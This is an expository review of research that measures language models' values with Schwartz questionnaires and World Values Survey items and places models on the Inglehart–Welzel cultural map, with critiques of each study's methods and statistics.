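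Such errors matter more when the countries are close together on the map. Suppose each axis depends equally on its five questions and the two components account for 39% of the variance, as in Tao and colleagues' analysis. If a translation shifts a country's answers to one self-expression question by 0.3 standard deviations, the country moves about 0.17 units along the horizontal axis. If the same shift affects all five questions, the country moves about 0.87 units. The distances Tao and colleagues report imply that Finland and Andorra are at most 0.41 units apart, and Finland and Jordan at least 3.9. Distortions of this size could easily make Finland and Andorra swap positions but could not close the gap between Finland and Jordan.

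## Giving Schwartz questionnaires to language models

The first researchers to measure the values of language models treated each model as a single respondent. In 2023 Ronald Fischer and colleagues gave ChatGPT descriptions of people who held a particular value and checked whether the text it produced fitted that value. Dorit Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2024) used Schwartz's theory to compare language models with people, with possible uses in mental health care in mind, and found both similarities and differences. Grgur Kovač and colleagues had already found that the values in ChatGPT's answers varied considerably with the context of the question. If so, one completed questionnaire is weak evidence about a model, and researchers need many, collected under controlled conditions.

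Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, collected 300 completed questionnaires at a time and asked whether they looked like the answers of 300 people. Each step of their procedure involves a choice that can distort the scores.

### Choices that affect the scores

Models can answer long questionnaires easily, so researchers can use the 57-item PVQ, which has three items for each of the 19 values. The PVQ has separate versions about men and women, and Rozen and colleagues used each for half of their questionnaires. A bigger problem is that Schwartz wrote the items for people. One item describes a person who thinks it is important to have a good time, and another describes a person who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens. Human respondents can compare these portraits with their own lives. A model has no social life or citizenship to compare them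 with, so its ratings may reflect what people usually answer, or the manner its developer trained it to adopt. Developers have probably also trained their models on texts about Schwartz's widely published theory and questionnaires, so a model could reproduce the expected pattern simply because it has learned it.

Researchers must also decide whose values the questionnaire is about. They can ask the model how much each person described is "like you", or they can tell it to answer as a particular person, such as a retired teacher who enjoys gardening. With a persona, the scores describe the model's portrayal of that character. The problem partly remains without a persona, because developers train chat models to answer in the character of a helpful assistant.

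Rozen and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 6 "without elaborating", which makes the answers easy to process but leaves no room for qualifications. The reply format can also change the ratings. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that asking models to reason step by step shifted the averages of all ten value scores, though by no more than 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model given all the items at once produces each rating with its earlier ratings in the context, so early answers can influence later ones. Rozen and colleagues also gave two Llama models the items one at a time, and found that neither approach was consistently better at reproducing the human ranking of values. But some of the value maps changed a lot. In one case, the smaller model's map moved much closer to the human map, while the larger model's moved further away.

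A single run is not enough, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, a model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and higher settings make less probable words more likely. Answers can vary even at low settings. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question in an emoji-prediction test five times at a temperature of 0.2, and the answers to more than half of the questions were inconsistent.

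More runs do nothing about errors that come from the wording or order of the questions. If a model tends to repeat its previous rating, for instance, items that stand next to each other will correlate in every run, whatever they are about. Researchers therefore need to shuffle the items and vary the wording. Rozen and colleagues describe no shuffling. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of s₁ between wordings and s₂ between runs of the same wording. The standard error of an average over W wordings, with R runs of each, is

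√( s₁² / W + s₂² / (W × R) )

If the standard deviation is 0.5 between wordings (s₁) and 0.2 between runs of the same wording (s₂), 300 runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.50. Splitting the 300 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to 0.16.

Researchers then centre the scores, as they would for people. Centring can't rank the values when a model gives the same high marks to everything that sounds good. When Rozen and colleagues assigned GPT-4 only a name, at a temperature of 0.7, six of the 19 values had centred scores of +0.65: both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction, and the concern and tolerance types of universalism. GPT-4 probably gave nearly all of the 18 items measuring these values the same rating.

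The last step is to compare the scores with human norms. Rozen and colleagues used Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. Average scores weren't comparable even between those groups, and there is less reason to expect the questionnaire to work the same way in people and models. Small differences between a model's averages and human averages therefore mean very little.

### A circle from 300 characters

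Rozen and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2. They ran five prompts 300 times each, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

| Prompt | What it adds to the basic instructions |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| Name | A title and a surname, chosen to represent five ethnic groups |
| Demographic | A random age, gender, occupation and hobby |
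| Generated persona | A character of two or three sentences that the model wrote earlier |
| Value anchor | A phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" |

The value-anchor phrases come from a different questionnaire, so the prompt doesn't repeat any PVQ items. There are 20 phrases, one for each of the 19 values and one about animal welfare.

For each set of 300 questionnaires, Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of the 19 values, 171 correlations in all, and used multidimensional scaling to turn them into a map. They then rotated the map to match the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. The results appear to be in the standardised form of this measure, in which 0 is a perfect match and 19 points scattered at random would average about 0.92. The table shows the results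 at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

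Only the value anchor matches the human map fairly closely in every model, and it does about as well at a temperature of 0. But other prompts work at least as well in some models. GPT-4 matches the human map just as closely with characters it wrote itself, and Gemma 2 27B does slightly better with a random job and hobby than with an assigned value. So a model can produce a human-like circle without being told which value to emphasise. The characters probably just have to differ enough in their values, and in some models a surname is enough to make them differ.

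Without a persona, the maps are poor. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 scored 0.92, no better than random points. Rozen and colleagues take their results as a sign that researchers cannot treat language models as "individuals" with a coherent set of priorities. The poor maps are weak evidence for this, because correlations can only be calculated from answers that vary. If an unusually consistent person filled in the PVQ 300 times, her ratings would hardly change, and the few correlations one could calculate would come from accidental mistakes. Rozen and colleagues also found that models without a persona sometimes rated items about the same value differently, which is better evidence of incoherence.

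### What the circle shows about the model

To find out why the value anchor works, Rozen and colleagues arranged each character's 19 scores in order around the circle, starting from the assigned value, and averaged the resulting curves. The assigned value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and the values on the opposite side scored lowest. A sine wave fitted the curves well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

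This is enough to produce the circle. Each character's scores follow the same kind of wave as in the earlier formula for human answers, with the peak at the assigned value. If the researchers assign values evenly around the circle, the correlations between values will form a perfect circle. The researchers choose this even spread, but the language model produces the wave by rating the neighbours of the assigned value highly, even though the prompt never mentions them.

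The wave shows that the models have learned which values tend to go together in people, but it is not evidence that the models have values of their own. A novelist who filled in the PVQ for 300 of her characters would probably produce a circle too, and nobody could tell from it whether she herself cares about security. Rozen and colleagues suggest using such correlations to test whether a model plays a consistent persona, and their method suits this purpose well.

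The average scores are more informative about the model, because the assigned values largely cancel out across the 300 characters. The rest must come from something else, such as the training text or the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The table compares some human averages with centred averages for four of the models, under the value anchor at temperature 0.

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
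|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | .79 | 1.18 | 1.52 | .80 | 1.57 |
| Universalism: tolerance | .37 | 1.26 | 1.93 | .90 | .92 |
| Hedonism | .23 | −.31 | .04 | −.51 | −.23 |
| Universalism: nature | −.10 | .98 | 1.17 | .01 | .56 |
| Tradition | −.72 | −.98 | −1.57 | −.68 | −.99 |
| Power: dominance | −1.40 | −2.14 | −2.14 | −1.86 | −2.30 |

Rozen and colleagues found rank correlations above .8 with the human order for many combinations of model and prompt, and concluded that models on average reproduce the human ranking. GPT-4's correlation in this condition is about .82, partly because both people and GPT-4 put tradition and the two kinds of power at the bottom. Among the other 16 values, the correlation is .70. All six models rank tolerance and the protection of nature higher than people do, and give hedonism a lower score. The persona about animal welfare may explain a little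 of the difference on nature, but hardly the full point by which GPT-4 exceeds the human average. Most of the models also score dominance lower than people do, even though the researchers assigned power to some of the personas.

### 106 models and 95,000 people

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people on Schwartz's ten values, using 242 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey rather than a Schwartz questionnaire. They tested 106 models, of which 23 were closed (available only through the companies' own services) and 83 were open (available for anyone to download). They asked each question in 625 imaginary situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, for a total of about 151,000 queries per model.

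They then converted the answers into scores on the ten values, and did the same for about 95,000 human respondents. They determined which values each question concerns and spaced its answer options evenly from 0 to 1, so that "very important" counts as 1 and "not at all important" as 0. A respondent's score on a value is the average of their converted answers to the questions assigned to it. For models, they weighted each option by the probability that the model would choose it.

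Each country and each model then becomes a cloud of points in ten dimensions. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between two clouds with the Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance W, where

W² = (distance between the centres)² + difference in spread and shape

The largest distance between two national groups was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even their nearest country, and about 92% of the squared gap came from the distance between the centres. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied country. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised core of values outside the human range.

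The spread in a country's answers comes from differences between its citizens, while a model's spread comes from asking one model the same questions in different situations. One citizen who answered the survey 625 times would also vary less than her country, so the model's narrow spread is not surprising. It is still a good reason not to use one model's repeated answers as a substitute for a sample of people.

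The claim that models converge is also doubtful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the average person and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.536, so the two models are at least 0.97 apart. If both measures use the same ten-dimensional scale, as they appear to, this is twice the largest distance between countries. Zhang and colleagues also say the large closed models cluster more tightly than the open ones, but they report an average spread of 0.159 for the closed models and 0.110 for the open ones. Their plots do show tight clusters outside the cloud of human points. However, they drew the plots with UMAP, which flattens many dimensions into two and preserves which points are close together better than it preserves the distances between points that are farther apart.

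### How survey questions became Schwartz values

All these scores depend on matching each survey question to the right values. Zhang and colleagues did this by majority vote among five language models, at least four of which they also tested. They treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity.

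In the one example they give, all five models assigned the question about how important friends are in one's life to stimulation and conformity, but it belongs under benevolence on Schwartz's definitions. In Rozen and colleagues' prompts, the phrase for one kind of benevolence even includes being a dependable and trustworthy friend. In the converted data, someone who says friends are very important to him scores higher on both excitement and obedience to norms, two values on opposite sides of the circle.

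Zhang and colleagues don't report a proper validation, which would compare the assignments with those of trained human judges, or the converted scores with PVQ scores from the same people. Their results still allow a rough test, because other researchers have established how people rank the ten values. In the converted data, the average person's three highest values are universalism, power and conformity, in that order. But both kinds of power come last in the human ranking described earlier, so the converted scores must be measuring something other than how people rank these values.

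A value's score depends on which questions are assigned to it. A question that nearly everyone answers with "very important" raises its value's average worldwide. Without correcting for this, researchers can't rank one value above another, for people or for models, so the finding that stimulation ranks first for the GPT models is unreliable.

The method also doesn't centre the scores to correct for how each respondent uses the answer scale. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types, and the "Quiet Conformist", who makes up 24.4% of humanity, scores low on all ten values. Many of these people may simply avoid the high end of answer scales. A similar habit could explain some of the distances between models and people. Gemini's distance of 1.505 is equivalent to a typical gap of 0.48 on each of the ten values, which are scored from 0 to 1. If the average person is near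 the middle of these scales, Gemini must have chosen options near one end on most questions.

The paper also describes its largest human type, the "Curious Idealist", inconsistently. In the text, this type is high in stimulation and self-direction, but in the table its top values are power, universalism and conformity.

The study provides good evidence that most of the models answered the World Values Survey very differently from most people. This finding doesn't depend on the Schwartz labels, because a wrong label can't create a gap between the models' answers and people's. However, claims about which values the models hold, including the claim that they resemble a rare human type high in stimulation and power, require a validated way of matching questions to values.

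### Axes derived from model text

Even a well-validated Schwartz scale might leave out something that matters in models, because Schwartz derived his values from human needs. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, built a taxonomy from text that models had written. They started from the psycho-lexical hypothesis, an old idea in personality research that any difference between people important enough to notice will have acquired a word. Psychologists who follow it collect words from dictionaries, ask people to rate themselves on each word, and look for broader dimensions in the ratings. Ye and colleagues consider models' ratings of themselves unreliable, so they had other models assess what the text expressed. Their method has five steps:

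1. Collect text from models and break it into "perceptions", short statements that express a value, such as the belief that art should bring joy. They used more than 46,000 of these.
2. Have a model called Kaleido name the values behind each perception. Together with words from an earlier study, this produced 1,183 different value words.
3. Remove near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent word of each pair. This left 123.
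4. Measure all 123 values in many "subjects". They combined 33 models with 21 prompts to get 693 subjects, asked each for advice on 123 everyday dilemmas, and had another model judge which values the advice supported.
5. Use principal component analysis to find a few dimensions behind the 123 scores, and drop words that don't clearly belong to one of them.

Humans have partly validated the models in the pipeline. In an earlier study, three annotators unanimously approved 91% of Kaleido's suggestions, and the model that judges the advice agrees with psychologists about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report no such figures for the models that matched their survey questions to values.

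The result has five factors. The last column shows the Schwartz value with which each correlates most strongly across the subjects.

| Factor | Typical words | Number of words | Alpha | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | .957 | Benevolence (.645) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | .919 | Security (−.779) |
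| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 15 | .842 | Security (.624) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | .761 | Achievement (.655) |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 4 | .722 | Universalism (.465) |

Social responsibility has a high alpha mostly because it contains 43 words. By the formula given earlier, its alpha of .957 implies an average correlation of .34, which is lower than the .39 implied by rationality's alpha of .722 from four words.

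Of the five factors, only rationality has no close counterpart among Schwartz's values. Risk-taking resembles the opposition between openness to change and conservation, and social responsibility resembles self-transcendence. The factors also form a rough circle of their own, with risk-taking opposite rule-following.

Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's in three ways. They used confirmatory factor analysis to check how well each system accounts for the correlations among the value words. They tested how accurately a simple classifier could pick the safer of two models from their value scores. They also trained a model towards target scores in each system and measured how harmless and helpful it became.

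| Test | Four Schwartz groups | Ten Schwartz values | Five new factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | .56 | .23 | .68 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | .10 | .11 | .12 |
| Accuracy in picking the safer model | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |
| Harmlessness after training (higher is better) | – | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after training (higher is better) | – | 2.13 | 2.16 |

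The new system does better on most of these measures, but none of the three systems fits the data well by the usual standard, a comparative fit index of at least .90. On the other index of fit, the new system is slightly worse than the other two. The comparison was also biased towards the new system. Ye and colleagues derived its five factors from half of their data and tested them on the other half, which probably contained many of the same models with different prompts. For Schwartz's system, they used a program that assigns each word to one of his values by comparing meanings. A poor fit may therefore mean that the program assigned the words badly, a problem shared by the 106-model study.

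The safety results have wide, overlapping margins and seem to rest on too little data. The four Schwartz groups are combinations of the ten values, so the ten scores contain at least as much information, yet the classifier did worse with them. This can easily happen when a classifier has few examples to learn from, and the paper lists safety scores for only 17 models. "Prediction" also overstates the result, because Ye and colleagues took the safety scores and the prompts for measuring values from the same benchmark. Explaining how to commit a crime lowers both a model's safety score and its score for rule-following.

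The gains from training are small, and Ye and colleagues give no margins of error for them. An earlier experiment with Schwartz's values reached a harmlessness of −1.52 using a different program to score the text. Changing the scoring program and some training settings improved this by 0.12, and changing the value system then improved it by only slightly more, 0.14.

A more basic problem is that about 95% of the 693 subjects were models playing a character with an assigned value, nearly always one of Schwartz's, because 20 of the 21 prompts were the value anchors from Rozen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues argue that this can't bias the structure, because telling a model to favour power doesn't determine how self-direction correlates with other values. That may be true of a single prompt, but the correlations depend on the whole set of characters. If half of them cared only about power and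 the other half only about benevolence, the opposition between the two would dominate the results. With characters spread evenly around Schwartz's circle, much of the variation will follow the circle, so it isn't surprising that four of the five factors resemble parts of it.

By the same argument, rationality is more interesting, because it appeared even though none of the prompts asked for it. It may be a dimension on which models differ and which Schwartz's list lacks. But it consists of only four words, one of which is neutrality, and it could reflect how thoroughly each model learned to give the balanced, well-supported advice that developers train assistants to give. Logic and objectivity also may not be values in Schwartz's sense, because he defines values as goals and people mostly use logic to reach other goals. Researchers could test the case for separate axes more fairly by repeating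 the analysis with characters unrelated to Schwartz's theory, such as the random jobs and hobbies in Rozen and colleagues' demographic prompt.

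## Placing language models on the cultural map

Researchers can also ask a language model the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, convert its answers into coordinates and see which countries are closest. In a 2024 paper, Tao and colleagues did this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which Tao and colleagues attributed to the composition of the training data. They told the models to reply with only a number or an option, and asked each question with ten different descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. They sent each prompt once, at a temperature of 0, and called the ten descriptions "not a comprehensive test of prompt wording".

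Nguyen and Ahmad give the result of that study as (3.35, 0.50), which they describe in one place as the average of the GPT models and in another as the position of GPT-4o. Either way, the result is about three units too far towards self-expression, since the models were prompted to reply as an average human being and an average survey respondent is at about (0.38, −0.01). The coordinates don't show whether the models represent the average person inaccurately or answered in their usual manner as assistants despite the prompt.

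### Ten positions from twelve models

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the experiment with 12 models and compared them with 88 countries that had complete data. Three models are commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and the other nine are small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote 30 versions of the instructions, combining each of the ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The positions below are averages over the ten neutral versions. The last column gives the share of questions on which a model failed their test for noise, which the next part explains.

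| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular-rational | Questions with more noise than signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 50% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
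| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 20% |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 50% |
| AceGPT 7B | – | – | 44% |

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place are in the self-expression half of the map, including the four from Chinese developers. The models vary widely on the vertical axis, where even two from the same family, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, are 4.8 units apart.

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western bias "replicates robustly", noting that the average of their ten models is only 0.39 units from the earlier result. But the models' vertical positions have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so their average could easily be near 0.5 by chance. Only GPT-4o and Yi are within one unit of the earlier point. Being in the right half of the map doesn't make a model's answers Western, since most of Latin America is towards the lower right, as are GPT-4o-mini, Phi-3 and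 Mistral. The results support a lean towards self-expression, but not a common position near Protestant Europe.

The distances are also uncertain. Nguyen and Ahmad calculated their map from country averages, so one unit on it may represent a smaller difference in answers than one unit on Tao and colleagues' map.

Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that training data explain the bias. If the data did, further training on Arabic text should move a model towards Arab countries on the map. AceGPT had such training, but it could not be placed because it refused to answer the question about national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale, only as an illustration, AceGPT fell near East Asia and Eastern Europe. This is weak evidence against Tao and colleagues' explanation, because it comes from one small model with an invented answer, and because every question was in English.

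Llama 3.1 8B had no position on the map because it refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. Developers often train models to avoid contested topics, and several of the ten questions concern such topics. Leaving out the models that refuse could bias a comparison, because the models that answer may also have been trained differently in other ways.

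### Noise and signal

Changing the tone of a prompt can move a model far across the cultural map. The friendly versions invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative ones told it to answer directly and decisively. Mistral 7B's largest shift from its neutral-tone position was 2.41 units, while Qwen2.5 3B's was only 0.11. Finland and Jordan are at least 3.9 units apart on Tao and colleagues' map, so at face value Mistral moved more than half that distance, though the comparison is rough because the units differ. On average, both tones moved the models towards self-expression and secular-rational values.

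To judge individual answers, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 versions of the instructions. The "signal", σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means a single answer is too noisy to distinguish the model reliably from the average of the group. Refusals eliminated 3 of the 120 pairs of model and question. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the remaining 117 (42%).

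The result depends on how the two kinds of noise are combined. Suppose that σ_seed is 0.4, σ_prompt is 0.8 and σ_culture is 1.0. Adding the first two gives a ratio of 1.2, so the pair fails. But independent errors partly cancel out, and the usual way to combine them is

√(0.4² + 0.8²) / 1.0 = 0.89

so the same pair passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition deliberately, as an upper bound on the noise. With the formula for independent errors, the rounded figures in their appendix give about 37 failures instead of 49, or 32% of the pairs. That is still a lot. Addition is particularly harsh on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because Nguyen and Ahmad ran these two at their default temperatures throughout. Their answers to the 30 versions therefore already contain random variation between runs, which σ_seed then counts a second time.

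A more serious problem is that σ_culture measures differences between models, not between countries. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question have a combined noise of 0.6. If the models' average answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the pair fails. But if the averages of the 88 countries have a standard deviation of 2.0, the same noise is only 0.3 of the spread between countries, and the answer is precise enough to tell a permissive country from a strict one. The ratio also depends on which models are included. Adding one model with eccentric answers would increase σ_culture and make all the others look more reliable. The test is suitable for checking whether two models differ, but the map is meant to show which countries a model resembles, and the spread between countries matters more for that.

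The ratio also describes single answers, while the positions on the map are averages over ten versions. If σ_prompt is 0.8 and the errors are independent, the average of ten answers has a standard error of 0.25. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of tone, because all ten neutral versions share the same one. The shift of 2.41 units is therefore stronger evidence against precise coordinates than the 49 failures.

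Some of the individual results show how much depends on details:

- The highest ratio, 5.56, is for AceGPT on abortion. It rests on only five usable answers from the ten repeated runs and nine from the 30 versions.
- On the justifiability of homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one under 25 of the other 29 versions. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models' answers to this question were far apart.
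- Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal by AceGPT. The question then had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When they restored the survey's own wording about the importance of God, the ratio fell to 0.95.

A low ratio shows only that a model's answers are consistent. Qwen2.5 3B had a ratio of exactly 0 on seven of the ten questions, but it is also the most extreme model on the vertical axis. A program that always replied "3" would be even more consistent. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore call their ratio a check of reliability, not validity.

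### Stable ranks with unstable scores

A model's rank may be more dependable than its coordinates. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 224 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two defensible actions. Half set sacred against secular values and half set obedience against emancipation, following Welzel's later version of the axes. A model's score on each axis is the share of its choices that favour the secular or emancipative side.

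The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles. The model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models at a temperature of 0:

- from American developers, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Sonar Pro
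- from Russian developers, A-vibe, Alice AI LLM, GigaChat 2 Max, GigaChat 2 Pro, T-lite, T-pro, YandexGPT and YandexGPT Lite
- from elsewhere, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Mistral Medium 3.1

Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to every scenario that both answered, so there were effectively 19 models.

To compare the rankings in different roles, themes or languages, Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W. If m conditions each rank n models without ties, then

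W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the conditions and the average total. If every condition produces the same ranking, W is 1. If the rankings are random, W averages 1/m with m conditions, so a W of .50 is no better than chance with two conditions but well above chance with seven.

Suppose that three models choose the emancipative action in 50%, 60% and 70% of scenarios when they give advice, and in 65%, 75% and 85% when they judge other people. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3 both times, so the totals are 2, 4 and 6, S is 8 and W is 1. The ranking is the same in both roles, although every score is 15 points higher in the second. A country whose people would choose the emancipative action in 68% of the scenarios scores higher than two of the models in the first role but only one in the second. A shift shared by all the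 models keeps their ranking but changes their coordinates, and so their positions relative to the countries, which stay fixed. A change of tone in Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment partly has this effect, since both tones pushed the average model in the same direction.

Didenko and colleagues found that the rankings agreed better than chance in every comparison. The table also gives the average correlation between the rankings, which is easier to compare across rows.

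| What varied | W expected by chance | W, emancipative | W, secular | Average correlation, emancipative | Average correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | .25 | .74 | .51 | .65 | .35 |
| Theme (7) | .14 | .65 | .50 | .59 | .41 |
| English or Russian (11 models) | .50 | .95 | .90 | .90 | .79 |
| Temperature (11 models) | .50 | .98 | .99 | .97 | .99 |

A correlation of .35 between roles is low for a ranking that is supposed to be stable. This is partly because each role has its own scenarios, so the rankings would differ somewhat even if role had no effect. Didenko and colleagues estimate that even a perfectly stable ranking would correlate across roles at only .56 on the secular axis and .80 on the emancipative one. The ranking is more stable at the ends than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both axes, while T-lite moved from 19th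 to fourth on the emancipative axis.

The scores shifted much more between roles than the ranks did. Averaged over all the models and both axes, the share of secular or emancipative choices was .57 when the model acted as an agent and .80 when it judged someone else's behaviour. Some models were far more sensitive to role than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek-V3.2's score varied by only .07 between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by .46. Each role has different scenarios, so some of this variation may come from the scenarios rather than the role.

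A larger weakness is that Didenko and colleagues always presented the two options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify automatically, the secular or emancipative action came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would look secular and emancipative in every role, theme and language, and its rank would be very stable. Didenko and colleagues report that an earlier pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of how many scenarios and models it covered. Part of the stability could therefore come from a tendency to pick the second option, which someone could check by repeating the test with the options swapped.

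Didenko and colleagues do not place the models they tested on the country map. The models' scores are shares of choices, while a country's coordinates come from standardised survey answers, and no human has answered the 224 scenarios. The ranking shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose emancipative actions more often than GPT-5, but it cannot show whether either model chose them more often than Swedes would.

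### Naming a country or changing the language

Tao and colleagues had found that naming a country in the prompt can move a model's answers towards that country's. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, measured the effect for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus in 40 countries. They asked the models what percentage of a population would choose each answer, rather than asking them to play a respondent, and averaged the results of ten repetitions of every query. Their map has its own units, in which the average country is 0.40 from the centre.

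When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced the average distance to 0.15 for Gemini, 0.18 for Claude, 0.19 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for Qwen. It moved the answers by 0.39 to 0.55 units, roughly the average country's distance from the centre or more. A model's usual position on the map is therefore the one it takes when nobody specifies whose answers are wanted.

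The errors varied more between countries than between models, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. A shortage of training data is probably not the whole explanation, since there is plenty of Japanese and Korean text online. Claude also placed countries too close together on the traditional–secular axis, where its positions had only 65% of the real spread.

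A change of language can have a similar effect to naming a country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey and the survey's own translations. They tested Aya-23 35B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Like Daryani and colleagues, they asked for percentages. Their measure is agreement with a country's answers, not a position on the map:

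agreement = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. This makes the scores look high. If everyone in a country chooses the first of four options and the model predicts that everyone chooses the second, agreement is still 1 − 1/3 = .67.

The table shows the average scores of the eight models for two countries. The local language is Chinese or German.

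| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | .812 | .841 |
| Local language, no country named | .837 | .861 |
| English, answering as a member of the country | .836 | .861 |
| Local language, answering as a member of the country | .859 | .877 |
| The previous prompt, plus five examples of real answers | .877 | .890 |

Switching to the local language helped about as much as assigning a nationality, and doing both helped more than either alone. For China, doing both closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect agreement. Across ten countries, eight models and three kinds of prompt, the local language improved agreement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit when they translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish for an early version of Claude.

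Didenko and colleagues also found little effect when they translated their scenarios into Russian. Ten of 11 models moved towards emancipative values, but the average change in either direction was only .03, and no model's change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If Russian prompts made the models answer like Russians, they should have moved the other way, because Russia is on the survival side of the map. The difference in task may explain the conflict with Liu and colleagues' results. When a model has to estimate how people answer, a question in Chinese can indicate that those people are Chinese. The language gives a model less reason to change its choice between two actions, because that task doesn't involve estimating anyone's answers.

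A developer's home country also seems to matter less than one might expect. When prompted in English with no country named, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that best matched those of the United States (.897) and Chile (.895), and least matched those of Egypt (.786) and Myanmar (.788). Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-4. The high score for Chile is less notable because the average of all countries' answers matched Chile even better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

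Detailed personas can move a model almost anywhere on the map. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) defined ten characteristics, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. The model then answered the map's questions as each persona. Without a persona, it was in the upper right, towards secular-rational and self-expression values. With the personas, its positions covered a much wider area than the countries do. Happy, trusting personas clustered towards the lower right and unhappy, distrustful ones towards the upper left.

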